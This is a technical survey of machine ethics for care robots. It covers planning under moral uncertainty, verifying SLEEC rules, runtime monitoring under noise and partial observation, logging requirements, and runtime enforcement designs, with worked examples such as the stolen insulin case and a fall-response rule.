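The budget, in the last row, is optional. It limits how much the agent may spend on morality before it reaches the goal. Without one, an agent that invests a firm's money might give to charity until the firm went bankrupt.

Policies are compared by *hypothetical retrospection*, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised for decisions under risk. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance of winning was good. Someone who takes the apple has to admit to passing up a good chance of something much better, so tossing the coin is the right choice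 whether or not it wins.

The planner does this for every possible history of every policy. A history is objectionable under a theory if, by that theory, another policy could have led to a better history *and* already looked better when the agent chose. The second condition means that a policy isn't faulted for bad luck. An objection under a lower-ranked theory doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favors the policy. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the sum, over the theories, of its probability of ending in a history that is objectionable under each one. The planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

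In a small version of the insulin case, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of two hours if he waits, so he survives with probability 0.16. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with 0.15, only Carla dies with 0.15, and both die with 0.1. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. There is therefore a utilitarian objection to waiting in the 84% of cases where Hal dies, and a ban on theft gives an objection to stealing in every case. With the theories ranked equally, the proceedings version of *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) scores these objections at 0.84 for waiting and 1.0 for stealing, so Hal should wait, even though stealing would raise his chance of survival from 16% to 75%.

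The bathroom case has a similar result. Suppose the robot can only enter or stay out, one theory counts harm, and another bans entry while someone is washing. Entering always raises an objection under the ban, so it scores 1. Staying out raises an objection under the harm theory only if the person has fallen, so its score is the probability of a fall. Even if that is 90%, the robot stays outside. Ranking the harm theory first blocks the ban's objections, which is strict priority again, and the robot enters as soon as entering has the slightest advantage in expected harm.

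### Searching for a policy, and the stolen insulin

The search has two stages. The first starts from the initial state with a rough estimate of how good each situation is on each consideration. It works outwards, repeatedly updating a situation's values from those of the situations that can follow it. It discards any option that exceeds the budget. It also discards an option if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. When the values stop changing and no promising situation remains unexplored, the second stage lists the surviving policies with all their histories and runs the retrospection. If several policies tie, the search chooses the one that uses the least of the budget.

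In the main test, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten-minute step without insulin, and there is a 20% chance that someone catches him on the way to Carla's. Carla has a 10% chance of dying in every step without hers. Kolker and colleagues report these results:

| Theories | Choice | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Carla first, then Hal | wait | 0 | 53.0 |
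| Hal first, then Carla | steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft | steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on uncompensated theft | steal, leave a large sum | 0.147 | 77.0 |
| Carla, with the goal and budget | steal | 0 | 52.1 |
| Carla and a ban on theft, with the goal and budget | steal | 0 | 62.5 |

They say that stealing in the first row matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk, but their own figures make this less obvious. Hal gets the insulin only if he survives two steps and nobody catches him, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. If he gets it, Carla spends about 18 steps without insulin, and her chance of dying is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Stealing therefore gives Hal about a 13% chance of living and Carla a nearly equal chance of dying, about 11%.

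Multiplying 0.128 by 0.85 gives 0.109, the score in the first row, so the objections seem to be Carla's. Kolker and colleagues suggest that they come from cases where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Waiting scores far worse because Hal almost always dies, and in nearly every such history his theory supports the objection that stealing offered a better chance. The method counts how often objections arise but not how much better the alternative was, so a 1% chance of saving Hal would count against waiting almost as heavily as a 75% chance.

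The ban on theft adds 0.128 to the score, the probability that he gets hold of the insulin. This is why it failed to stop him here, although it did in the small version, where stealing was certain. Leaving a large sum, which has a 70% chance of covering the cost, cuts the addition to 0.038. (The paper lists Carla's theory one rank lower in that run, but the score of 0.147 fits equal ranks.)

In the last row, Hal steals despite a ban on theft, and nobody objects. The goal is for Hal to have insulin, and the planner removes policies that miss the goal or exceed the budget before it compares the rest. Every remaining policy involves some chance of theft, so none can be cited as a better alternative under the ban. A score of zero means only that no remaining policy was better. If a robot's goal is to have towels in the bathroom by nine, the same method could make walking in on someone look blameless.

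The running times are averages of five runs on a 2020 laptop, and the proceedings version gives 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds. These times are weak evidence of how fast the method would run in a real home, because the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, of which the search explored at least 243, and at most eight policies reached the second stage. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Unlike a constraint, the method always returns a policy when there is one within the budget.

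### No neutral scale

A utilitarian theory might score stealing 3.4 points above waiting, while another theory forbids stealing outright. Neither specifies how many points of welfare one theft is worth, and a third theory that did would be just another competing theory. Many philosophers doubt that any neutral scale exists for comparing them. An earlier system had theories vote on actions, but Kolker and colleagues noted in 2023 that it had difficulty comparing a utilitarian score with a verdict of permissible or impermissible.

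Hypothetical retrospection avoids comparing those numbers, since each theory yields either an objection or none. But the planner then adds up the objections from equally ranked theories, which puts them on a common scale where every objection counts the same. An objection to a theft under one theory weighs as much as an objection to a death under another. This may be a fair default when nobody knows which theory is right.

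The answer also depends on how people count theories. In the small insulin case, suppose Hal's doctor and his sister each propose a theory that puts lives first. Both theories produce an objection whenever waiting kills him, so waiting now scores 1.68 against 1.0 for stealing. This reverses the answer, though nobody has offered a new argument. The printed formula has a related flaw because it counts every history that supports an objection, which would give stealing a score of 3 instead of 1. Splitting "Hal survives" into "Hal survives well" and "Hal survives weakly" would raise the score further. Counting each theory once per history, as the diagram does, avoids this.

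Even within one theory, values may not all fit on a single scale. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury counts −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people accept. Their 2023 version sorts values into classes, so that no number of apples is worth as much as a holiday. This brings back the strict order, in which a tiny chance of the higher good outweighs any amount of the lower.

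Designers could also keep the theories separate. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) formalise several principles, including utilitarianism, a duty to do no harm and the doctrine of double effect, so that a program can check a plan against each one. A robot could act when every principle permits the plan and ask a person when only some do. This seems right for decisions that can wait, such as whether a camera may stay in a bedroom. For urgent decisions, such as how to respond to a thud at night, it helps only if someone answers quickly.

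Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories and ranks to *stakeholders*, meaning the owners, regulators and people affected who must approve the system. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders for their values doesn't guarantee that a system is correct, and that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. (Dennis is an author of both papers.) For the bathroom door, though, the most important stakeholder is the woman herself, and the robot can ask her on her first day whether it may come in if it hears a thud and she doesn't answer. Her reply can't settle what to do about a visitor in the bath, but on most evenings the robot wouldn't have to weigh her privacy for her.

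## Checking compliance before and during operation

Once the designers and the household have settled what a robot should do, somebody has to check that the robot does it. They can do part of this before the robot leaves the laboratory, by comparing its design with its SLEEC rules. The rest has to wait until the robot is in the home, where a runtime monitor can track its behavior and good records help people find out why something went wrong.

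### A late call from the kitchen

The engineers of the ALMI care robot draw its control software in RoboChart, a language for diagrams of states and transitions. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation in which the rules are also written, and a model checker called FDR searches for a run of the design that breaks a rule. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) combines these steps so that engineers get a list of the rules the design passes and fails.

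For each run, the checker ignores every event that the rule doesn't mention and asks whether the rule permits what is left. Calinescu and colleagues print a counterexample for R3, the rule about calling after a fall. It comes from the faulty design mentioned earlier, in which the engineers had mistakenly given the robot's current task priority over emergencies:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens in the model |
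|---|---|
| before | mealtime arrives, the robot tells the user, and a minute later it starts fetching ingredients |
| 0 | the user falls, and the robot goes on fetching |
| 3 | the robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | the user agrees to a call, and the robot makes it |

Removing the kitchen events leaves a fall, five clock ticks, the user's assent and a call. Each tick is one minute and R3 allows four minutes, so the design fails. The robot spent three minutes on ingredients and took two more to call after abandoning them. Removing either delay would make the design comply with R3.

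Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault because it appears only when the man wants help. If he refuses help, R3 requires no call, so the slow robot complies. The model checker tries both answers.

The clock ticks only once a minute, though. If events can happen between ticks, a call four ticks after the fall may come almost five minutes after it, and the checker would still accept the call. One-second ticks would reduce the error to a second, but the checker would have many more states to search.

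A pass also proves compliance only in the model, where a fall is represented by the event *HumanOnFloor*. If the real camera doesn't recognise a man lying behind the sofa, the event never occurs and R3 never applies, so the robot still complies with the rule while he lies there. SLEEC rules leave designers to decide how a robot learns about its surroundings, so the proof can't cover perception. It doesn't cover the telephone line either, because a call in the model is complete whether or not anybody answers. Engineers can generate the robot's code automatically from the verified diagram, which avoids some programming mistakes, but the computer running it can still freeze, as the computers on the STRANDS robots did.

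### Watching a single fall

For the rule "after a fall, call within four minutes unless a responsive user refuses", a runtime monitor needs a clock and a handful of states:

| State | What the monitor reads | Next state | Verdict on this fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | a fall | waiting, with the clock at 0 | undecided |
| waiting | a call within 4 minutes | called | met |
| waiting | a refusal from a responsive user | released | met |
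| waiting | the clock passes 4 minutes | late | broken |

Here is what it reports on three short records:

| Record, in minutes after the fall | Verdict |
|---|---|
| no answer at 1, call at 3 | undecided until 3, then met |
| assent and call at 5 | undecided until 4, then broken |
| no answer at 1, record stops at 2.5 | undecided |

The second record is the kitchen run, in which the monitor reports the violation when the four minutes are over. The call a minute later doesn't change the verdict. In the third record, the robot may have crashed, or somebody may have copied the log too early. A monitor on a separate computer would at least keep its clock running after a crash and report the violation at minute four.

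Even a monitor this small requires choices about what the rule means. It accepts a refusal at any time before the deadline, whereas under Feng and colleagues' reading of "unless", only a refusal at the moment of the fall counts. If the fall sensor fires repeatedly, the monitor should keep the earliest deadline that is still open, because restarting the clock each time would let a sensor that fired every minute postpone the deadline forever.

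Each of these verdicts concerns one fall. The rule covers every fall, and the user may fall again, so for the rule as a whole the monitor can report "broken" or "undecided" but never "met", even after five years without a violation.

### What a finite record can settle

Standard temporal logic judges complete runs, which may go on forever, while a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. Given a record and a requirement, the monitor returns

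- *true* if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the requirement,
- *false* if no possible continuation does,
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

These monitors reach a true or false verdict as early as the record allows. *Monitoring of real-time properties* applies the same scheme to requirements with deadlines.

A monitor can confirm that "the user will eventually be visited" is true at the first visit, but it can never report a violation, even if the user spends five years alone, because the norm sets no deadline. If the norm is instead "the user will be visited by six o'clock", the monitor can report a violation at six if nobody has come. However, the deadline may make the norm stricter than anyone intended, since a visit at five past six now violates it.

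For some requirements, no finite record of what a robot does can show that they have been met or violated. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives the example "Every request is acknowledged". An open request may still be acknowledged later, and even if every request so far has been acknowledged, the robot may ignore the next one. Researchers have disagreed about which properties count as monitorable. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), an early definition included only certain *safety* properties, meaning properties whose violation always shows up in a finite record. A later definition also included properties that a finite record can confirm.

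Engineers usually discard requirements that fall outside these definitions, but *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows how to check them in part. Suppose the norm is that either the user opts out of visits on his first day or the robot acknowledges every request for a visit. If he opts out, the monitor can report "true" that evening. If he doesn't, the monitor will never report anything, and it would help the family to know this in advance.

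A monitor can settle more requirements if it has a model of the robot, because the three verdicts otherwise take into account every imaginable continuation, including ones the robot would never produce. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) considers only the continuations that the robot's design model allows. In its example, a rover inspects waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store and must return and abort its mission if it reads orange or red radiation. After a red reading, every continuation in the model ends in an abort, so the monitor can report that "the mission will eventually be completed" is false before the rover has aborted. If the rover hasn't yet visited all five waypoints, the requirement to visit them also becomes false. A care robot's monitor could similarly warn a family at noon that the robot's battery won't last until the evening check.

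Such a prediction can only be as accurate as the model, so the tool first compares each event with the model and returns a fourth verdict, "rejected", if the event doesn't fit. This verdict means that the robot's behaviour no longer matches the model used for the predictions, not that the robot has broken the requirement. Rejections could happen often over years of service, since a model made at installation may not include a new stairlift or a second resident.

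### When the record is wrong

Messages also get lost or garbled on their way to a monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, offer a logic for working out which requirements are immune to which kinds of noise. They model four kinds, which would affect the fall monitor as follows:

| Noise | Example | What the monitor concludes |
|---|---|---|
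| loss | the fall never reaches the monitor | nothing, because its clock never starts |
| corruption | the user's "yes" arrives as "no" | the duty to call has ended |
| repetition | the fall arrives twice | the same as before, if it keeps the first deadline |
| wrong order | the call arrives before the fall | broken, although the robot called in time |

Accurate time stamps would fix the last case. Repetition is harmless here, but it would cause errors when checking a limit of two interruptions a day, because a single interruption reported three times would look like a violation.

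Most mistakes will probably come from perception, and the problem is worse because falls are rare. Suppose a man falls once every 100 days on average, and a detector checks the video from his camera in ten-second clips, missing 5% of falls and raising a false alarm on 0.1% of the other clips. At 8,640 clips a day, it would raise about 864 false alarms and 0.95 real ones in 100 days. Only about one alarm in 900 would be real, even though the detector judges 99.9% of ordinary clips correctly.

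A much better detector might miss 5% of falls and raise one false alarm every 20 days. In 1,000 days there would be 10 falls, of which it detects 9.5 on average, and 50 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is then

9.5 / (9.5 + 50) ≈ 16%.

If the robot calls within four minutes of every alarm, the monitor will report no violations, even though five in six calls bring someone out unnecessarily. It will also report no violation when the detector misses a fall. A monitor that relies on the robot's own camera can check whether the robot responds correctly to what the detector reports, but it can't check whether the detector is right.

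Designers could give the monitor a second source of information. Suppose the man wears a watch that confirms 90% of the falls the camera detects and 5% of its false alarms. If an alarm counts only when both devices detect a fall, 77% of alarms are real, but the system now misses 14.5% of falls instead of 5%. Counting an alarm from either device would reduce the misses but increase false alarms. The two devices may also fail together. If he takes off the watch to shower, and the bathroom has no camera to protect his privacy, neither device will detect a fall there.

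### Admitting what the monitor doesn't know

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor for an observer who sees only part of the system. The monitor reports true or false only once the observer has seen enough to know which is correct. This is a sensible standard for sensors that are reliable but incomplete. But if a camera can miss any fall, the observer can never know that the robot responded to every fall, even with years of records.

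*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for different kinds of uncertainty. One is "undefined", which means that nothing the monitor could observe later would show whether the requirement was satisfied or violated. For example, the robot's microphone may fail just after a fall, and the robot then makes no call. Whether it broke its duty depends on an answer that was never recorded and that no later event will supply. A carer who sees "undefined" knows to ask the man instead of waiting for the monitor. Two more verdicts apply when the outcome is still unknown, one if the monitor has ruled out ever seeing a violation and the other if it has ruled out ever seeing satisfaction.

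A monitor could also report the probability that the robot broke its duty. With the better detector, that probability is 16% if the robot makes no call after an alarm and the man says nothing. It drops to 1.6% if the microphone picked up a "no" that has a 10% chance of coming from the radio, assuming the two errors are independent. The supplier could add up these probabilities over a year to get an expected number of violations and compare it with a limit.

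These numbers depend on how often this man falls, which nobody knows when the robot arrives. If he fell every ten days, about two in three alarms from the same detector would be real. A probability based on the wrong fall rate could do more harm than a result of "undecided", because it looks like a measurement. But the robot still has to respond to a doubtful alarm, and a rough probability helps it choose how. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to let SLEEC rules prescribe different responses at different levels of certainty. For example, the robot might ask again at 16% and call immediately at 80%.

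### Norms without an observable test

Sensors can't directly detect whether a robot respects a resident's dignity, but designers can choose proxies that a monitor can check, such as knocking before entering, not interrupting, and keeping quiet about incontinence when there are visitors. A robot can pass every check and still humiliate a man by using a nursery voice to congratulate him on finishing his soup. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, work on ethical and legal requirements is likely to reveal whole classes of properties that existing specification languages can't express.

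People already monitor norms such as respect for dignity without sensors. According to *Monitoring norms*, by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, institutions monitor legal norms and peers monitor social ones, while moral norms depend largely on a person's own reflection. A robot can't be trusted to reflect on whether it has humiliated someone, so the people who live with it are probably the best monitors of dignity. Somebody from outside the home could ask them in private every month how the robot treats them. Counting complaints would be easier, but it would miss residents who can't complain or don't dare to. Reports on the robot's compliance should list norms like this as "not monitored", because a count of zero violations would look like good conduct.

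### Records for a later inquiry

Suppose a man spends the night on the floor and his daughter wants to know why the robot didn't call. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state. To answer the daughter, investigators would need to know:

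- whether the detector raised an alarm,
- what the robot heard when it asked him, and how it classified the answer,
- which version of the rule was in force that night, and who had last changed it,
- whether the robot placed a call, and whether the call went through.

Investigators can also run a monitor over the log afterwards. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes doing this for MASCOT, a remotely operated manipulator that works inside the JET fusion reactor. Luckcuck wrote a formal model by hand from the plain-language safety documents and checked the system's behaviour against it. Writing the model revealed that the design was underspecified at one point. Care protocols, like the one on the Marquis family's wall, are probably underspecified in places too.

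IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that Winfield also helped to write, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5. It has separate levels for several groups, including users and accident investigators, because a log that is useful to an investigator may make no sense to a user.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system's provider, and any organisation that uses it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, 2 August 2028. Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on what it does and which product laws cover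 it. One that infers a resident's emotions from her face is likely to count.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, adds a requirement that machines record data about the safety decisions made by software that performs safety functions. The data must remain available for a year.

The AI Act would require a care home that uses a high-risk robot to keep the robot's logs, but the Act's duties for users don't cover private, non-professional use. If the logs stay on a family's own robot, outside the supplier's control, the Act doesn't seem to require anyone to keep them.

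### Years of recording in a home

A camera that recorded continuously for five years would collect 43,800 hours of video from a man's home, nearly all of it irrelevant to any inquiry. The robot could instead save only ten minutes of video around each alarm, which with the better detector would total about 109 clips, or 18 hours, over five years. That is a reduction of more than 99.9%, but the robot would save no video when the detector missed a fall, and a missed fall is one of the most likely reasons for an inquiry.

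A compromise would be to encrypt all video, keep it for 24 hours and then overwrite it unless somebody asks the robot not to. The video of the night would then still exist when the daughter finds her father in the morning. The robot could keep a written log of alarms, answers, rule changes and calls for much longer. This seems better than either extreme, because most questions about compliance need only the log, and when someone has spent a night on the floor, people usually find out within a day. But 24 hours would be too short for a man who lives alone and has no visitors until the weekend, so he might reasonably choose a longer period.

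The log is private too. Six months of entries could show when he goes to bed, how often he gets up at night, and which of his children he has stopped taking calls from. The robot can store the log in the home and let the supplier read it only with his permission, or that of someone he has named in case he can't give it. The supplier shouldn't be able to delete entries, since the inquiry may be into its own software. Whether the man should be able to delete them is a harder question. The log records his home and his life, but if he can erase any entry, so can a relative who has his password and wants to hide what happened that night.

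## Stepping in before a norm is broken

An enforcer sits between the part of the robot that decides what to do and the motors and loudspeaker that carry out the decision. If a man is on the floor at night and the robot doesn't call for help, an enforcer could place the call. With only a log, people may learn the next morning why the robot didn't call, after the man has spent the night on the floor. Unlike a monitor, which only has to recognise a violation, an enforcer has to predict it and have a better action ready.

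Researchers have tried out four rather different designs on robots or in computer games:

| Design | Receives | Computes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ethical governor | evidence about a patient and a carer | which of its rules somebody has broken | words and gestures for the robot |
| consequence engine | positions of the robot and people, and possible actions | a simulation of each action | a danger score for each action |
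| normative supervisor | the current state, possible actions and norms | which actions would break a norm | the permitted actions, or the least bad |
| SLEEC@run.time | conditions such as "the room is too warm" | which clause of each rule applies | tasks that override the robot's plan |

### A governor for difficult conversations

The first ethical governor was for armed military robots. It checked each proposed use of lethal force against constraints from international humanitarian law, and it could only set a variable that gave permission to fire. Shim and Arkin adapted it for people with Parkinson's disease in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so that carers misread a patient's feelings and the relationship suffers. The robot sits in on sessions between patient and carer and intervenes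 when someone's dignity is at risk.

The governor turns data from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat into true-or-false statements. Under six rules based on these statements, the robot should intervene if the patient shouts, swears repeatedly, interrupts, stays silent for too long or leaves the seat, or if either person is in danger. To detect shouting, for example, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes. The rule applies when the patient's voice stays above that average, plus a margin, for a set time.

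If several rules fire, the governor ranks them in an order an expert has set, with safety first. It picks a spoken line ("Let's calm down now") and a gesture, and can add gestures for lower-ranked rules if they use different motors. It also keeps a short history so the robot doesn't repeat an intervention that has just failed.

This governor checks the behaviour of the people in the room, whereas the military version checks the robot's own plans. Five of its six rules apply only to the patient, so a carer could shout at him, swear and talk over him without triggering any rule, unless this counted as a danger. Leaving the seat counts as breaking an obligation, so the robot would tell a patient that the session isn't finished even if he were going to the toilet. The rules for angry patients come partly from a manual on treating substance abuse. A Parkinson's expert who reviewed them asked for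 interventions that don't blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised the rules and actions in response.

Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati later put the governor on a humanoid robot. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes how they filmed staged interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour. Such interviews can show whether viewers find an intervention appropriate, but not whether the robot's presence helps patients keep more of their dignity.

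### Simulating the next ten seconds

A rule can only fire in situations that its authors described. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, instead gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the engine scores the danger of each of the robot's actions from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

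| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into her at low speed, which keeps her out of the hole.

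Under this rule, the robot's own safety counts only when its choice makes no difference to hers, so it would jump into the hole to lower her score from 4 to 3. The rule also ignores her wishes, so if a woman decided to risk the steps down to her garden, the robot would get in her way whenever the simulation predicted a fall. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes a similar component, an "Ethical Layer" that evaluates behaviour before the robot carries it out, and presents it as suitable for consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results.

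Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. A second e-puck played the person, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that only the ethical robot could sense. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, and the robot reconsidered its choice every half second. That allowed 300 seconds of simulation per decision, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of 30 actions.

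On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was in danger, it intercepted and saved that robot every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about 14 runs. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) explains that the robot could change its decision every half second, so it dithered between the two. In one run it could easily have reached one of them, but both ended up in the hole. Its successes with two robots depended on luck, because small differences in where and when the robots started sometimes made one seem endangered first.

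When two people are in equal danger, the robot doesn't need a principle about whose life matters more. It only needs to pick one at random and stick with that choice unless the person becomes safe or impossible to reach. The e-puck couldn't do this because it had no memory of its last decision. A care robot would have the same problem if two frail residents stood up at once at opposite ends of a lounge.

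The experiment also made prediction easy. An external tracking system gave the robot everyone's position, the map was programmed in advance, and the simulated "person" drove straight ahead unless something got in its way. Residents are harder to predict because they stop, turn round and change their minds. Winfield wrote in July 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

### Filtering what a robot has learned

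A robot trained by reinforcement learning ends up with an estimate of how good each action is for its task, but these estimates may take no account of norms. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a *normative supervisor* that filters the actions, developed with colleagues from 2021. At every step:

1. The supervisor receives the current state and the actions available.
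2. It translates them, together with the norms, into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions would break a norm.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes whichever of the rest its learned policy rates highest.

Neufeld gives two versions of the third step. The quick one runs the prover once and removes every action it proves forbidden. The thorough one runs the prover separately for each action, assumes the agent has taken that action, and checks whether any duty is left unfulfilled.

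The quick version has trouble with duties that more than one action can fulfil. Suppose a robot must summon help and can either phone the daughter or press an alarm. If the supervisor derives a duty to do each, the robot can't fulfil both, because it can do only one thing at a time. If the supervisor derives neither duty, it leaves the robot free to do nothing. The thorough version avoids this because the duty to summon help is fulfilled after either action. It takes longer, but the computing time still grows only polynomially with the number of rules.

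If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor chooses the lesser evil. The thorough version picks the action with the fewest violations. If all violations count equally, leaving a man on the floor (one violation) ranks above waking his neighbour and interrupting a phone call to get help (two). In the quick version, Neufeld makes a norm more important by adding a copy of it, so breaking it counts twice. A norm would have to appear six times to outweigh five minor breaches. The copies act as whole-number weights, so enough minor breaches can still outweigh a grave one.

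Neufeld tested the supervisor in simple computer games, including Pac-Man. The player's character eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, but after eating a special pellet he can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. Complying means giving up those points, so the game is a reasonable small model of a conflict between task and norm.

Without any norms, an agent trained to hunt ghosts won 90.9% of 1,000 games, scored 1,608 points on average and ate about 1.7 ghosts per game. An agent trained to avoid all ghosts won 90.5% and averaged 1,208 points. Not eating ghosts should lower the average score by about 400 points and leave the win rate almost unchanged.

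Other versions test harder kinds of norm. A "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones, either because the ban covers only blue ghosts or because a permission to eat orange ones is an exception to a general ban. A "passive" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if he does, he must stand still while eating. The duty to stand still applies only when he breaks the first duty, like a care robot's duty to delete a recording it should never have made. In some situations in the maze, every move breaks the norm, presumably when ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor.

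Neufeld concludes that filtering is effective but flawed, and works best combined with a second method that changes the agent's training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. The agent learns its task and compliance as separate objectives, and the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. Training can teach an agent to avoid places where it often ends up breaking norms, which a filter alone can't do.

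### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

SLEEC@run.time enforces SLEEC rules on a robot that already has its own planner. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* tests it on the humanoid robot for people with diabetes mentioned earlier. The full set of rules, slightly shortened, is:

| Rule | When it applies | Normal response | Exceptions, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
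| S1 | the patient is ready to train | greet him in his language and start | he values privacy: also close the door; the room is too warm: ask to keep the door open; permission was not asked: do nothing |
| S1a | he has agreed to keep the door open | greet him and start | – |
| S1b | the room is too warm and he has not agreed | close the door and alert the nurse | – |
| S2 | he isn't exercising during training | show the next exercise after a minute | too few repetitions: encourage him; already encouraged: ask what he wants; physical problems from the exercise: suspend the session and alert the nurse |
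| S2a | he is exercising and says he is tired | encourage him | he prefers silence: do nothing |
| S3 | someone asks for his data | share it | no consent, or the person isn't authorised: refuse and explain |
| S4 | he asks for food between meals | explain why he can't eat now | low glucose: give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| S5 | he isn't ready at mealtime | remind him to eat | asleep: wake him gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert the nurse; in REM sleep: don't wake him, inform the nurse; risk of hypoglycaemia: alert the nurse |
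| S6 | he is ready at mealtime | deliver the meal | he wants something outside the diet: explain the diet and deliver the meal; his training allows it, or he is very distressed: deliver an approved alternative |

The system runs in a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. The *monitor* turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, so that 26 °C or more becomes "too warm". The *enforcer* handles analysis and planning by sending these conditions to a server, which works out the robot's obligations. The *executor* turns the obligations into tasks, such as speaking or displaying an exercise, which the robot carries out before anything else it had planned.

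The server holds the rules as an *abstract state machine*, a formal model that a computer can run step by step. If a rule's trigger is true, the machine checks the exceptions in order, stops at the first false one, and gives the response for the last true condition. All the rules run in parallel. Designers can specify what must never happen, such as the robot opening and closing the door at the same time, and check the model against this before the robot enters service.

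This nested reading of "unless", proposed by Troquard and colleagues, has some surprising results. Under S5, if a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), the robot alerts the nurse immediately only if he is in REM sleep. If he is awake, the robot reminds him to eat. If he is in another stage of sleep, it may spend five minutes gently waking him before alerting the nurse. The risk of hypoglycaemia probably belongs in its own rule.

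S2 has a similar gap. If a man finishes all his repetitions and then feels knee pain, the robot gives him the next exercise a minute later, because the exception for physical problems applies only after he has done too few repetitions and the robot has encouraged him. The paper defends this order as a way to tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem, but that reason doesn't cover someone who has done everything the robot asked.

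S1, as printed, seems to contain a mistake. If a patient values privacy and the room is too warm, the robot should ask to keep the door open, unless it has not yet asked. The robot therefore never asks, and the patient's session never starts. The last exception was presumably meant to apply when the robot has already asked.

Four experts reviewed the rules, all of them computer scientists who had published on SLEEC methods. A diabetes nurse might have questioned S5.

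### What the tests measured

To test enforcement, the researchers generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out the correct obligations for each. A TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, stood in for the humanoid, with simulated sensors and actions, and the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation connected over Wi-Fi. The software produced the correct obligations in all 750 cases. This is good evidence that it applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are good, since the researchers derived the correct answers from the rules themselves. If the rules called for only a reminder to a man with low blood sugar, software that gave only a reminder would pass.

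After conditions changed, an obligation arrived in 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Running the state machine took under 2 milliseconds of that. The researchers also made 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, and the server's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The largest published rule set they considered has 39 rules for a car, and the server averaged 15 milliseconds for a set of about that size.

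These delays are short enough for a robot that reminds people about lunch, but they end when the obligation reaches the robot, before the robot acts on it. The paper notes that a robot can safely change its behaviour only from a stable state, so one carrying a tray may have to put it down first, which could take a hundred times as long as the computing.

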